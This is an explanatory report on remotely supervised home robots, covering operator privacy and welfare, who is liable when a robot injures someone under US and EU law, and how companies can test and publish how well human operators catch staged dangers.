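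A company that hires operators abroad could use the savings on wages to pay for closer supervision, but a customer in California would find it hard to take action against a contractor's employee in another country who had copied a video. The company should therefore keep recordings where its customers live, let foreign operators see only the live video, and accept responsibility in its customer contract for what those operators do with it.

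### The operators' own position

Tau records its operators as well as its customers. It logs every movement command operators send, partly to train software that could eventually replace them. The logs can also protect operators, for example by showing that an operator accused of opening a drawer never touched it. The company should tell both operators and customers what it records about them, how long it keeps the records and who can see them.

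An operator may also see someone collapse, a parent hit a child or a resident who has died. Social media moderators see disturbing material too, but usually after the event, whereas an operator watches it happen and may feel responsible for stopping it.

Operators need clear instructions for these moments. One button should stop the robot and connect the operator to a supervisor who has the address and can call the emergency services. A colleague should take over the rest of the visit, and the operator should get a paid break from the screen and access to counseling. No confidentiality agreement should prevent an operator from speaking to a counselor or reporting a crime.

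The company also has to decide in advance what operators should report. Operators who reported everything that looked illegal would be acting as police informants in customers' homes, but if they were told to report nothing, they might have to keep quiet when they saw a child being hurt. A reasonable rule is to report immediate danger to a person and anything else the law requires, and to tell customers about the rule before they book.

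## Settling who is responsible for harm

When a robot hurts somebody, an operator may be steering it, watching it or not connected, and the injured person usually cannot tell which. The operator's involvement affects who has to pay and what the injured person has to prove.

Suppose a robot drops a pan of hot water and scalds a visitor. The robot's maker, the company running the service, the operator and the owner could each be legally liable to pay compensation. Sometimes one business is both maker and service company, as 1X is with NEO.

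### Three ways to claim compensation

To prove negligence, the visitor has to show that someone owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the burn. American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For example, having an operator watch only this robot for the two minutes it carries the pan costs about 83 cents at $25 an hour. If that prevents one $100,000 injury in every 50,000 trips, it prevents an average of $2 of harm per trip, so a company that skipped it would look careless. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the comparison shows why it is hard to justify skipping a cheap precaution.

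An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. To claim against the company, a visitor burned by a robot has to prove that the remote operator was careless and was doing the company's work at the time. This rule matters because few operators could afford to compensate someone for a serious burn. The rule helps less when the operator works for an outside contractor, because the visitor may then have to prove that the robot company itself was careless, for instance in choosing or training the contractor.

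Under strict product liability, the visitor has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone was careless. The visitor can usually claim even though somebody else bought the robot. Strict liability generally covers businesses that make or sell products, not those that provide services, so it fits a robot that a family owns better than one hired for a two-hour clean.

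### One accident in four versions

The details vary between countries and between US states, but the main claims would look like this.

| What happened | Who could be liable | What the visitor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was acting alone | Maker, service company, perhaps owner | A defect made the robot drop the pan, or someone carelessly let it carry hot water near people |
| An operator was steering | Operator and employer, perhaps maker | The operator made a careless mistake, or the controls were defective |
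| An operator missed an alarm | Service company, operator, perhaps maker | A response to the alarm would have prevented the burn, and carelessness or a defect explains why none came |
| The connection failed | Maker, service company, rarely owner | The robot had no safe fallback, and one would have prevented the burn |

If the robot was acting alone, the visitor's best claim is usually against the maker. A hand that opens while holding a full pan suggests a defect, and some US courts let a jury infer a defect from an accident that would not normally happen without one. The maker may reply that the visitor bumped the arm. If the robot was a NEO, the visitor would also ask why its software let it pick up the pan, since 1X's early rules bar NEO from handling anything hot. An owner who bypassed that rule could share the blame.

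An operator who was steering the robot is liable for harm caused by doing something a reasonably careful operator would have avoided, such as swinging a pan past a visitor at full speed. The operator's employer would then normally pay. But a dropped pan does not by itself prove that the operator was careless. Some control programs open the robot's hand whenever the operator is not squeezing the trigger, and a court could treat that as a design defect. Under shared control, establishing whether the operator or the grasping software released the pan may require a record of every command. If the owner was steering through a phone app and headset, the owner is liable in the same way, but there is no employer to pay, so the visitor may depend on the owner's home insurance.

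A missed alarm matters only if responding to it would have prevented the burn. If the alarm sounded one second before the robot's hand opened, even an attentive operator would have been too slow. If it sounded 20 seconds before, the operator had time to respond, but may have missed it because the company employed too few operators or sent them too many false alarms. The visitor could argue that the company was careless in these choices, whatever the operator did.

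Lost connections are common, so neither the maker nor the service company can easily dismiss one as bad luck. The visitor would have to show that the robot lacked a safe fallback, such as standing still with its grip closed. A claim against the internet provider is less likely to succeed, because the robot's designers should have expected the connection to drop. An owner who unplugged the router while the robot was carrying a pan of hot water might share the blame, but a well-designed robot would keep hold of the pan anyway.

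### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) would make several of these claims easier. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under rules from 1985.

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. If a cloud-based model makes the robot release the pan too early, the model's developer can be liable as a manufacturer, alongside the company that built the robot.

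The directive also extends the maker's responsibility beyond the sale. A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so it remains responsible for a home robot that it updates regularly. A maker that designs a robot to keep learning also remains liable for harmful behavior the robot learns.

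Makers are still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in their control. This defense could matter for new technology, although member states may remove it for some products. It would be hard to use if a robot dropped a pan, because people in the industry already know that robots drop things.

#### Whether a human operator is a "related service"

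The directive treats a "related service" as part of the product if the maker controls the service. A related service is a digital service that is connected to a product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive's examples include traffic data for a navigation system, a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature, and a voice assistant. None of them involves a person controlling a product remotely.

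There is a good argument that remote operation qualifies as a related service. Without an Expert, a NEO robot cannot do a chore it has not learned, and the Expert works through a network under 1X's control. The EU extended liability to related services because they affect safety as much as physical parts do, and so does a person moving the robot's arms.

On the other hand, the liability directive does not cover services as such, and steering a robot remotely is human labor done over the internet. A 2019 EU consumer law distinguishes digital services from other services that are merely delivered digitally. The liability directive does not adopt that distinction, but a court might still find it persuasive.

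The video link, control software and alarms will probably count as software or related services, so a fault in any of them could make the robot defective. Courts will have to settle whether the operator's own decisions also count. If they do not, the visitor can still sue under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

Companies that bring a robot to the customer face similar uncertainty. A company that builds robots for its own cleaning service counts as a manufacturer even if it never sells them. A company that buys its robots counts as a manufacturer only if it puts its own brand on them or substantially modifies them.

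#### Getting evidence from the company

A visitor would find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form where appropriate. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

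The court must presume that the robot was defective if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the claimant shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A hand that opens unexpectedly while the robot is working in a kitchen might well count as an obvious malfunction. If the case is still too complex to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

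### Whether EU machinery law covers a home robot

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023) applies from January 20, 2027, and contains the most detailed legal requirements for remote supervision. But it excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage equipment or radio equipment. The EU's explanatory text gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A humanoid robot that connects to Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, so the regulation covers it only if it is not a household appliance, a term the regulation does not define.

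The evidence is mixed on whether a home robot counts as machinery under the Machinery Regulation or is excluded as a household appliance. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation*, a guide for businesses, includes service robots. Van der Hoeven's *AiMOGA Humanoid Robot Receives CE Certification for Hardware and Software* reports that a humanoid called Mornine received certificates under both the older machinery rules and the radio rules. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers*, an industry guide, treats robot lawnmowers as machinery. However, the European Commission's guide to the older rules, which had a similar exclusion, described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and left out gardening machines. On that reading, the mower is a poor comparison, and a robot that a family buys to clean and load the dishwasher could well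 be an appliance.

A robot that a company uses commercially to clean customers' homes is less likely to qualify for the exclusion from the machinery rules. The same model could therefore face stricter rules when a cleaning service brings it than when a family owns it, although the family's robot spends far more time near children. A robot outside the machinery rules must still meet other safety laws, including the EU's general product safety rules. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) notes that these rules have imposed duties on manufacturers since December 2024.

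#### What the "supervisory function" requires

For robots that it does cover, the regulation distinguishes between supervising and driving. A supervisory function lets a person check on autonomous mobile machinery from a distance, without watching permanently, and give it limited orders. Where such a function is relevant, the regulation sets these conditions:

- The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state.
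- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working.
- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the operation, and an alert about any dangerous situation that requires intervention.
- The machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The last condition probably does not require constant watching, because the definition describes the surveillance as "non permanent". On-call assistance could comply if the alerts and controls stay connected whenever the robot is working. But the robot would have to stop if it lost that connection, and an operator who saw only a blurred picture might not have the complete view the rule requires.

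An operator who takes over the arms to move a pan does more than the supervisory function allows. The regulation calls someone responsible for a machine's movement a driver, even if they guide it by remote control. A remotely driven machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. A Tau operator who switches between watching and steering could therefore move between the two sets of requirements several times during a visit.

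Whichever role the operator has, the control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while following a supervisor's orders. The regulation also requires that a lost connection not make a machine drop what it is holding. If the robot in the fourth version of the accident was machinery, the visitor could use this rule to argue for a presumption of defect. Under another provision, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration," which would help an operator whom a company blamed for losing focus after two hours.

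### When the AI Act's oversight duty begins

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the act, postponed this duty for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The previous deadline was August 2, 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

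The amendment also obliges the European Commission to add requirements matching Article 14 to the machinery regulation, to apply by the same date. Robots that count as machinery will be subject to those requirements rather than to Article 14 directly.

For a home robot outside the machinery regulation, Article 14 could apply directly through the radio equipment rules, but only if the robot's AI is high-risk. To be high-risk, the AI generally has to be a safety component or the product itself, and the law has to require an outside body to assess the product. Under the amendment's narrower definition of a safety component, software that detects people so that the robot can stop would probably qualify, but software that only automates a chore would not. Article 14 may therefore never apply to some home robots.

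Even in 2028, a maker could keep selling a high-risk model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements if it had lawfully sold the same model before the deadline and had not significantly changed the design. Article 14 may therefore not cover a robot that a family buys in 2029.

### Safety law in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. In California, the visitor could prove a design defect by showing that the robot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The visitor could instead show that the design caused the burn, and the maker would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That might be hard for a maker that let its robot carry open pans if a locking lid would have prevented the accident.

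Federal consumer product safety law works mostly after a product goes on sale, since most consumer products need no government approval first. A company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. A robot sold to families is clearly a consumer product. It is less clear whether the law covers a robot that only a cleaning company buys and operates, even though it also works in people's homes.

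In August 2026, the San Mateo County Board of Supervisors adopted a resolution telling its staff to draft a permit ordinance for humanoid robots. According to KQED, the county could become the first to make companies pay for permits before they use humanoids at work. The resolution notes that California has no comprehensive framework for commercial humanoids. It concerns commercial use, so a cleaning service that visited homes might need a permit under such an ordinance, but a family with its own NEO probably would not.

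Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, said it was not intended to put guardrails on the technology. Permit fees would help fund the response to lithium-ion battery fires. A permit could give the county a useful list of companies operating there, but without conditions on supervision or insurance it would do little for the scalded visitor. Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council raised the more relevant question of who is accountable when something goes wrong.

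### Blaming the nearest human

The operator is easy to blame, because their name is on the session and the company can say that someone was in charge. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

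One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank. They misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe. A robot operator who stops the wrong movement because the video has frozen would be in a similar position.

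Legal duties can reinforce the tendency to blame the human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that US rules hold pilots responsible for a flight even while software is flying the plane. This is easier to justify for pilots, who have long training and authority over the whole aircraft, than for a remote worker who connected to a robot in a kitchen 15 seconds earlier.

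The opposing argument is that naming a responsible human gives companies and staff a reason to be careful. If nobody is answerable for a robot, an operator may look at their phone, and a manager may leave a bad alarm in place because fixing it is no one's job. Laws that make employers pay for their employees' mistakes rest on the same reasoning, because the prospect of paying encourages employers to train people properly.

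Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, which was avoidable. It also criticized Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The driver deserved some blame, but was the only one to receive a criminal penalty. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

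Holding people responsible makes them more careful only when they can change the outcome. Punishing an operator for failing to stop a pan in half a second does not make visitors safer, and it may lead other operators to hide their mistakes. The company should first compensate the visitor, then examine what the operator could see and do in the time available. It can discipline an operator for watching a film on duty, but a named manager should answer for the number of robots per operator, the alarm settings and the length of shifts, because that manager has the authority to change them.

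### What service terms can change

Companies also try to limit their responsibility through contracts. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the customer's deposit, even for negligence, as far as the law allows. The deposit is a small fraction of the robot's price and would cover little of the cost of treating a burn. However, buyers must accept separate terms of sale before they receive a robot, so the cap may not apply to an accident at home.

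Such a cap should not bind the visitor, who never agreed to it, and it may not protect the company from the buyer's claims either. The European Union's liability directive bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person under its rules. California law, which governs 1X's pre-order terms, generally does not let makers use a contract to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers. California courts also refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care.

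A company can also restrict where customers may use its robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), for a four-legged robot, state that it is "not intended for in-home use or use near children" unless its documentation provides otherwise. If a customer ignored this and a child got hurt, the company could argue that the customer had misused the robot. A company that sells housekeeping robots cannot make that argument, because it expects them to work in homes. In the EU, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker has to allow for the foreseeable behavior of children and users who lose concentration.

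Tau requires an adult to stay home, and such a rule can also shift blame. 1X's pre-order terms contain no such rule. If the robot scalded a visitor, Tau might argue that the adult should have moved the visitor away or ended the visit. Under the EU directive, the host's carelessness would not reduce what the maker of a defective robot owed the visitor, although the maker might recover some of the money from the host under national law. If the robot scalded the host instead, their carelessness could reduce their compensation. Many US states let a jury divide fault among everyone involved, including the host.

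An owner's ability to end a session raises the same problem. AiNews' *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches* reports that NEO's owners can do this at any time. This protection is valuable, but a company could also use it to argue that the owner chose to let a risky session continue. Companies should say plainly which dangers they expect residents to watch for. If the terms require only that an adult be home, the company should not claim afterwards that the adult was its safety supervisor.

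### The records an accident investigation needs

Most disputes over who is responsible for harm depend on facts that only the company's computers can record. For example, a video of a falling pan would show who got hurt, but not whether the operator was controlling the robot or what the operator could see.

| Record | What it would settle about the pan |
|---|---|
| Control mode, with the time of every handover | Whether the operator, the owner or the software was moving the arm |
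| Video as the operator saw it, including blurring and frozen frames | Whether the visitor was visible on the screen |
| Delay in each direction | Whether the operator saw the danger in time |
| Alarms, and when each appeared on the screen | Whether the operator missed an alarm or never received it |
| Commands from the operator and the software | Whose command opened the hand |
| Software version and settings | Whether a recent update changed the grip |
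| Operator workload, including robots assigned, alarms in the past hour and time since a break | Whether the company had made a miss likely |

The robot's own recording may be sharp and complete even when the operator's picture was blurred and two seconds late, so it cannot replace a record of what the operator saw. A reviewer who watched only the robot's recording might not understand why the operator failed to see a visitor in the home.

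The European Union's machinery regulation requires some of these records. Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each software upload. Self-learning machines must also record how their safety software made decisions and keep those data for one year. The regulation reserves both logs for showing authorities that the machine complies, so companies may resist giving them to an injured visitor. If the required logging equipment is missing, courts should presume that the robot was defective.

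Keeping records for one year is too short for compensation claims, because the liability directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company could record continuously, delete most of the video after a few weeks, and automatically preserve the ten minutes around any injury, protective stop or complaint. It should store a copy of the preserved video where neither the operator nor the operator's manager can alter it.

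The clocks on all the computers also need to match. Suppose the robot sends an alarm at 10.0 seconds and the operator sees it at 10.2. The robot's hand opens at 11.3, the operator presses stop at 11.5, and the command reaches the robot at 11.6, which is 0.3 seconds too late. The operator reacted as quickly as anyone could expect. But if the operator's computer clock is half a second slow, the log will show the button press at 11.0, before the hand opened, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the robot ignored it.

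## Testing whether the supervision works

To find out how many accidents its operators would prevent, a company has to stage dangers, count how many the operators stop, and work out what went wrong with the rest. Good records can explain an accident, but without these tests, the company's only evidence of protection is that an operator was connected.

### Following a rescue step by step

An operator prevents an accident only if the danger is visible on their screen, they or a detector notice it, someone responds within the time budget, and the response is correct. Suppose a company stages 200 dangers in a mock home. The rates below are assumed, and each applies only to the dangers that passed the step above it.

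| Step | Success rate | Dangers still on course for a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is visible to the operator | 80% | 160 |
| Operator or detector notices it | 70% | 112 |
| Someone responds within the time budget | 90% | 101 |
| The action is right | 95% | 96 |

share of dangers stopped = 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

The operators stop fewer than half of the dangers, even though none of these rates looks alarming. To stop 90%, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

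Improving the weakest step helps most. If operators noticed every danger on their screens, they would stop 68% of all dangers. They would stop 60% if every danger appeared on their screens, 53% if they always responded in time, and 50% if they always chose the right action. A company with these results should therefore work on attention and camera coverage before it pays for a faster connection.

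Improving one step can also make another worse. An extra camera might raise the share of dangers visible on screen from 80% to 95%. But if the second picture distracts operators and they notice 59% of visible dangers instead of 70%, they still notice only about 56% of all dangers, the same as before. The company therefore needs to repeat the whole test after each change.

### Slow responses behind a good average

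Suppose an operator must respond to a danger within two seconds. An operator who takes 1.2 seconds nine times out of ten and 6 seconds the tenth time averages about 1.7 seconds, which is within the limit, but still responds too late one time in ten. An operator who always takes 1.9 seconds is never late, despite having a slower average.

The average response time also leaves out dangers that got no response, so an operator who misses the hardest cases may have a better average than one who catches them slowly. A company should instead report the share of all staged dangers that got a response in time, separately for each kind of danger.

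### Staging faults, lost connections and busy periods

The most realistic test takes place in a furnished apartment on the company's premises, which operators connect to as if it were a customer's home. Staff put a glass where the robot's elbow will hit it, roll a child-sized dummy toward the arm, or make the software report that the robot is holding a cup it has dropped. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when.

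The results of Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment are comparable because all participants watched the same recorded runs and the researchers knew in advance where the robot would fail. The researchers measured response times from when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. In a home, timing should start at the first visible sign of danger, since a child could be hurt long before ten seconds have passed.

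*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends testing robots while their surroundings keep changing and checking the outcome independently. In a test of supervision, the test dummy should therefore keep rolling while the operator decides what to do. Someone other than the operator should then judge the result from cameras fixed in the room, because the robot's own cameras may have missed whatever the operator missed.

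To test how the operator and robot respond to a lost connection, the company should cut off the video in some trials and freeze it in others, because a frozen picture of a quiet kitchen looks much like a live one and is harder to notice than a blank screen. The test should record how long the operator takes to notice the freeze, whether the robot reaches a safe fallback state, and whether the operator checks the robot's surroundings before restarting it.

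A company can test how its operators handle a busy period by sending them twenty alarms within a minute, including one from a robot that has left a tap running in the mock home. The main result is how long that robot waits for an operator. The company should also check the answers to the other nineteen alarms, since hurried operators may give wrong ones. Extra staff need to be ready to take over so that customers' robots don't wait during the test.

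### Fake weapons in real luggage

Tests in a mock home can't show how operators behave during an ordinary visit. To measure this, a company could insert recorded dangers, such as a toddler in the kitchen, into the operator's live video. Airports have long tested luggage screeners in a similar way.

US aviation officials described a system called threat image projection in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). To keep screeners diligent and record their responses, the system shows them images of guns and other items that are not in the bags. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Donald Broadbent's 1964 writing about people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products.

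The system typically adds a fake item to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag might also contain a real weapon.

The largest study of how well this measures performance is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compares the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fakes were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fakes. A home service should likewise expect its operators to notice real children less reliably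 than inserted ones.

Part of the reason may be that many fakes look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Staff might learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Adding a realistic toddler to moving video would be harder, because the lighting and angle have to stay right as the robot's head turns.

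Another problem is that supervisors may come to recognize the tests. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 test images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The average screener saw 345 test images in six months. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognize the images. A home service with 50 recorded dangers would have this problem much sooner.

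The data can also show when operators' performance drops. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research center, describes a study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on. A home service could use its own results to decide how long operators should watch, which would be better than relying on Mackworth's clock experiments.

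Fake dangers create a risk in homes that they don't at airports, because the added image might hide a real person, or the operator might steer the robot into a table to avoid a toddler who isn't there. The company should insert them only when nobody is near the robot, and have a second person watch the unaltered picture. During the test, any command from the operator should stop the robot. Afterwards, the operator should have to check the live picture before the robot moves again, just as airport screeners have to recheck the bag.

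Buser and colleagues argue that airports still need covert tests. Screeners who see only fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. Covert tests also cover work away from the screen, such as searching a bag by hand. A home service can run equivalent tests in a mock home, or by visiting a household that has agreed to let an employee walk into the robot's path.

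### How many tests are enough

Suppose operators stop every danger in a series of tests. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. With no misses in 300 staged dangers, a company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, but with only 30 tests that limit rises to about 10%. One miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the company would need about 475 tests with only that one miss to get back to 1%.

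*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that people who report no adverse events also need to say how thoroughly they looked for them. A home service that relies on operators to report their own misses will find few of them.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If the 300 dangers consist of ten kinds with 30 tests each, the company has shown a miss rate below 1% for the mixture but only below 10% for any one kind, such as staircases. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred tests on two excellent operators provide little evidence about the other thirteen on the team.

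A small trial is enough to reveal a serious problem. If operators stop 14 of 30 dangers, the true share they would stop is probably between about 30% and 65%, so the service is not ready. A company can wait to run the large trial until it has fixed the obvious faults.

Comparing individual operators takes more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, which took 159 to 324 fakes. Missing three tests out of ten is therefore mostly bad luck, and a poor reason to discipline an operator.

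### Why drills can flatter operators

Danger is more common in a drill than in real work, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. If a robot comes close to hurting someone once in 200 hours and the company stages one danger an hour, the operator meets danger about 200 times as often as usual. The miss rate in the drill is probably lower than the miss rate in real work.

Making the drills rarer would be more realistic but more expensive. If operators' time costs $25 an hour, 300 drills cost $7,500 at one an hour and $60,000 at one per eight-hour shift. A company could run some drills at each rate and compare the results. If operators miss 10% of hourly drills and 20% of those that come once a shift, they will probably miss an even larger share of real dangers, which are rarer still.

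Airports partly avoid this problem because they never stop showing screeners fake threats, so the screeners are always tested under their normal working conditions. A home service could do the same, but only if it kept running drills. If it ran frequent drills for a month, published the miss rate and then stopped, its operators would go back to watching hours of uneventful video and the published rate would no longer apply.

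### Comparing supervised and unsupervised robots

To tell whether operators make a home safer, the company needs to know what would have happened without them. Even a high rescue rate doesn't prove that they do, because the robot might have stopped by itself in some of those cases, and operators can cause accidents too.

A simulation can run the same event with and without human help. After each intervention, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation and compared how much of the tunnel system the robot explored with how much it explored when left alone. Intermediate and experienced participants improved on the robot's own performance, but some novices made it worse. In the tunnel where the robot went wrong only near the end, it explored more without human help. The researchers also cite a 2022 comparison by Nicole Robinson and colleagues, who ran 16 real search and rescue missions. Expert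 operators helped by redirecting robots to cover more of the area or get through difficult terrain, but some of their interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

Figure's test in 30 rented homes is a useful model for trials with real robots, although it compared two versions of the software rather than supervised and unsupervised robots. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure gave each trial its own starting arrangement and used the same arrangements for both versions. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind. In a trial of supervision, operators would know they were taking part, but the people scoring the videos would not need to know which robots had an operator.

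Trials in customers' homes are much harder because injuries should be rare. Suppose an unsupervised robot hurts someone once in 10,000 hours and an operator would halve that rate. A trial would need roughly 460,000 hours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Removing the operator from chores that may depend on one would also be wrong. Companies will therefore have to rely mainly on tests in mock homes with dummies, and on more frequent events such as dropped objects and unexpected contact with people.

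These trials should also count the harm that interventions cause. An operator can drop a glass while taking over the arm, or stop the robot where it blocks a doorway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test runs contain a danger. The operator prevents 48 accidents but also intervenes unnecessarily in 45 (5%) of the other 900 runs. If one in ten of those unnecessary interventions breaks something, the operator causes four or five accidents.

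If only 10 of the 1,000 runs include a danger, the same operator prevents about five accidents and causes about five. The supervision may still be worthwhile if the operator prevents burns and breaks only glasses, so the company needs to record how serious each accident was or would have been. The tests should also include harmless surprises, such as a dog crossing the far side of the room. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes of a screener's decision, and a test with only dangers can produce just two of them, hits and misses.

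### Why counting interventions is misleading

The number of times operators step in is easy to collect, but it doesn't show how many dangerous situations they missed. Suppose two services each report two interventions per 100 hours. In the first, the robots got into two dangerous situations and the operators stopped both. In the second, the robots got into twenty and the operators noticed only two.

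A falling count of interventions is equally ambiguous, because the robot may have improved or its operators may have stopped paying attention. Counting the robot's mistakes separately helps to tell these apart. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) gives an example from the company's partner Weave, which operates laundry-folding robots with help from remote specialists. When the companies added Weave's data to the early training of Physical Intelligence's general-purpose robot software, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50%, and runs of two or more missed grasps fell by 42%. Since both fell by similar amounts, the robot had probably improved. If interventions had halved while missed grasps stayed the same, Weave would have had reason to check whether its specialists were still paying attention.

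The share of time a robot works autonomously has the same weakness. The Physical Intelligence page also reports that a warehouse robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. In an eight-hour shift, that would leave about 17 minutes of human control, which could be one long rescue or about a hundred adjustments of ten seconds each. The percentage also doesn't show whether a person was watching the rest of the time.

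### What companies should publish, and what they have published

To judge a supervised home robot, a buyer or regulator would need these figures:

- the number of staged dangers of each kind, and how many passed each step of the rescue
- the share of responses within the time budget, and the response time that the slowest 5% exceeded, both during the busiest hour
- how often the company staged dangers per hour of watching, and whether it still does
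- the results of frozen pictures and lost connections
- unnecessary interventions, and any harm that interventions caused
- injuries, unexpected contacts with people and breakages per 1,000 robot-hours, for each operating mode
- the number of robots per operator during the tests and in normal service
- who ran the tests and who judged the results

As of early December 2026, no home-robot company appears to have published a miss rate for its operators or the results of staged emergencies. Most of the available numbers measure how well robots do chores. Figure's results from the 30 rented homes are the most detailed, but Figure did not measure how well the people standing by to protect the test did their job.

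Weave's numbers come closest to measuring supervision because they include interventions per load. However, its specialists stepped in to get presentable folds, and the published videos come from a San Francisco laundromat. Weave also sells a home robot, Isaac 0. When it gets stuck, a remote operator makes an adjustment lasting 5 to 10 seconds, according to the engineering news site Electronics360. That figure does not include the time the robot waits for help.

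1X has mainly described who controls NEO and when. Token Runner quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying in an October 2025 reply to a video reviewer that every action labeled as AI in the launch video was fully autonomous. Such labels are useful, but a household that books an Expert still can't tell how likely that person is to notice a toddler.

Companies have an understandable reason not to publish their test results. A service that reported stopping 48% of staged dangers would look worse than a competitor that reported nothing, even if the competitor's operators stopped only 20%. Regulators or insurers could remove that disadvantage by requiring every service to run the same tests and publish the results. This requirement could start with San Mateo County's proposed permits.

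## Changing the supervision as the robot becomes more autonomous

A company cannot rely on this year's miss rate next year, because the robot and its operators' work will have changed. Suppose that after a year of updates, a robot can fold towels, load the dishwasher and open most cupboards by itself. An operator who used to steer it for hours now gets two requests for help a week. The household is probably safer, but the operator is probably worse at taking over. The company has to decide how much supervision is still worth paying for.

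### Harder cases and less practice

This problem arose in factories decades ago. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who automate a job to get rid of unreliable people still leave people the tasks the designers can't automate. In a home, those might be dealing with a cupboard door that keeps swinging shut or a drawer that has come off its rails.

The work left to operators takes more skill than the old job did. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshot and had to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators who are out of practice also find it harder to interpret what they see. If a glass slips while they are steering the robot, they cannot easily tell whether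 the gripper is worn or they squeezed the trigger too lightly.

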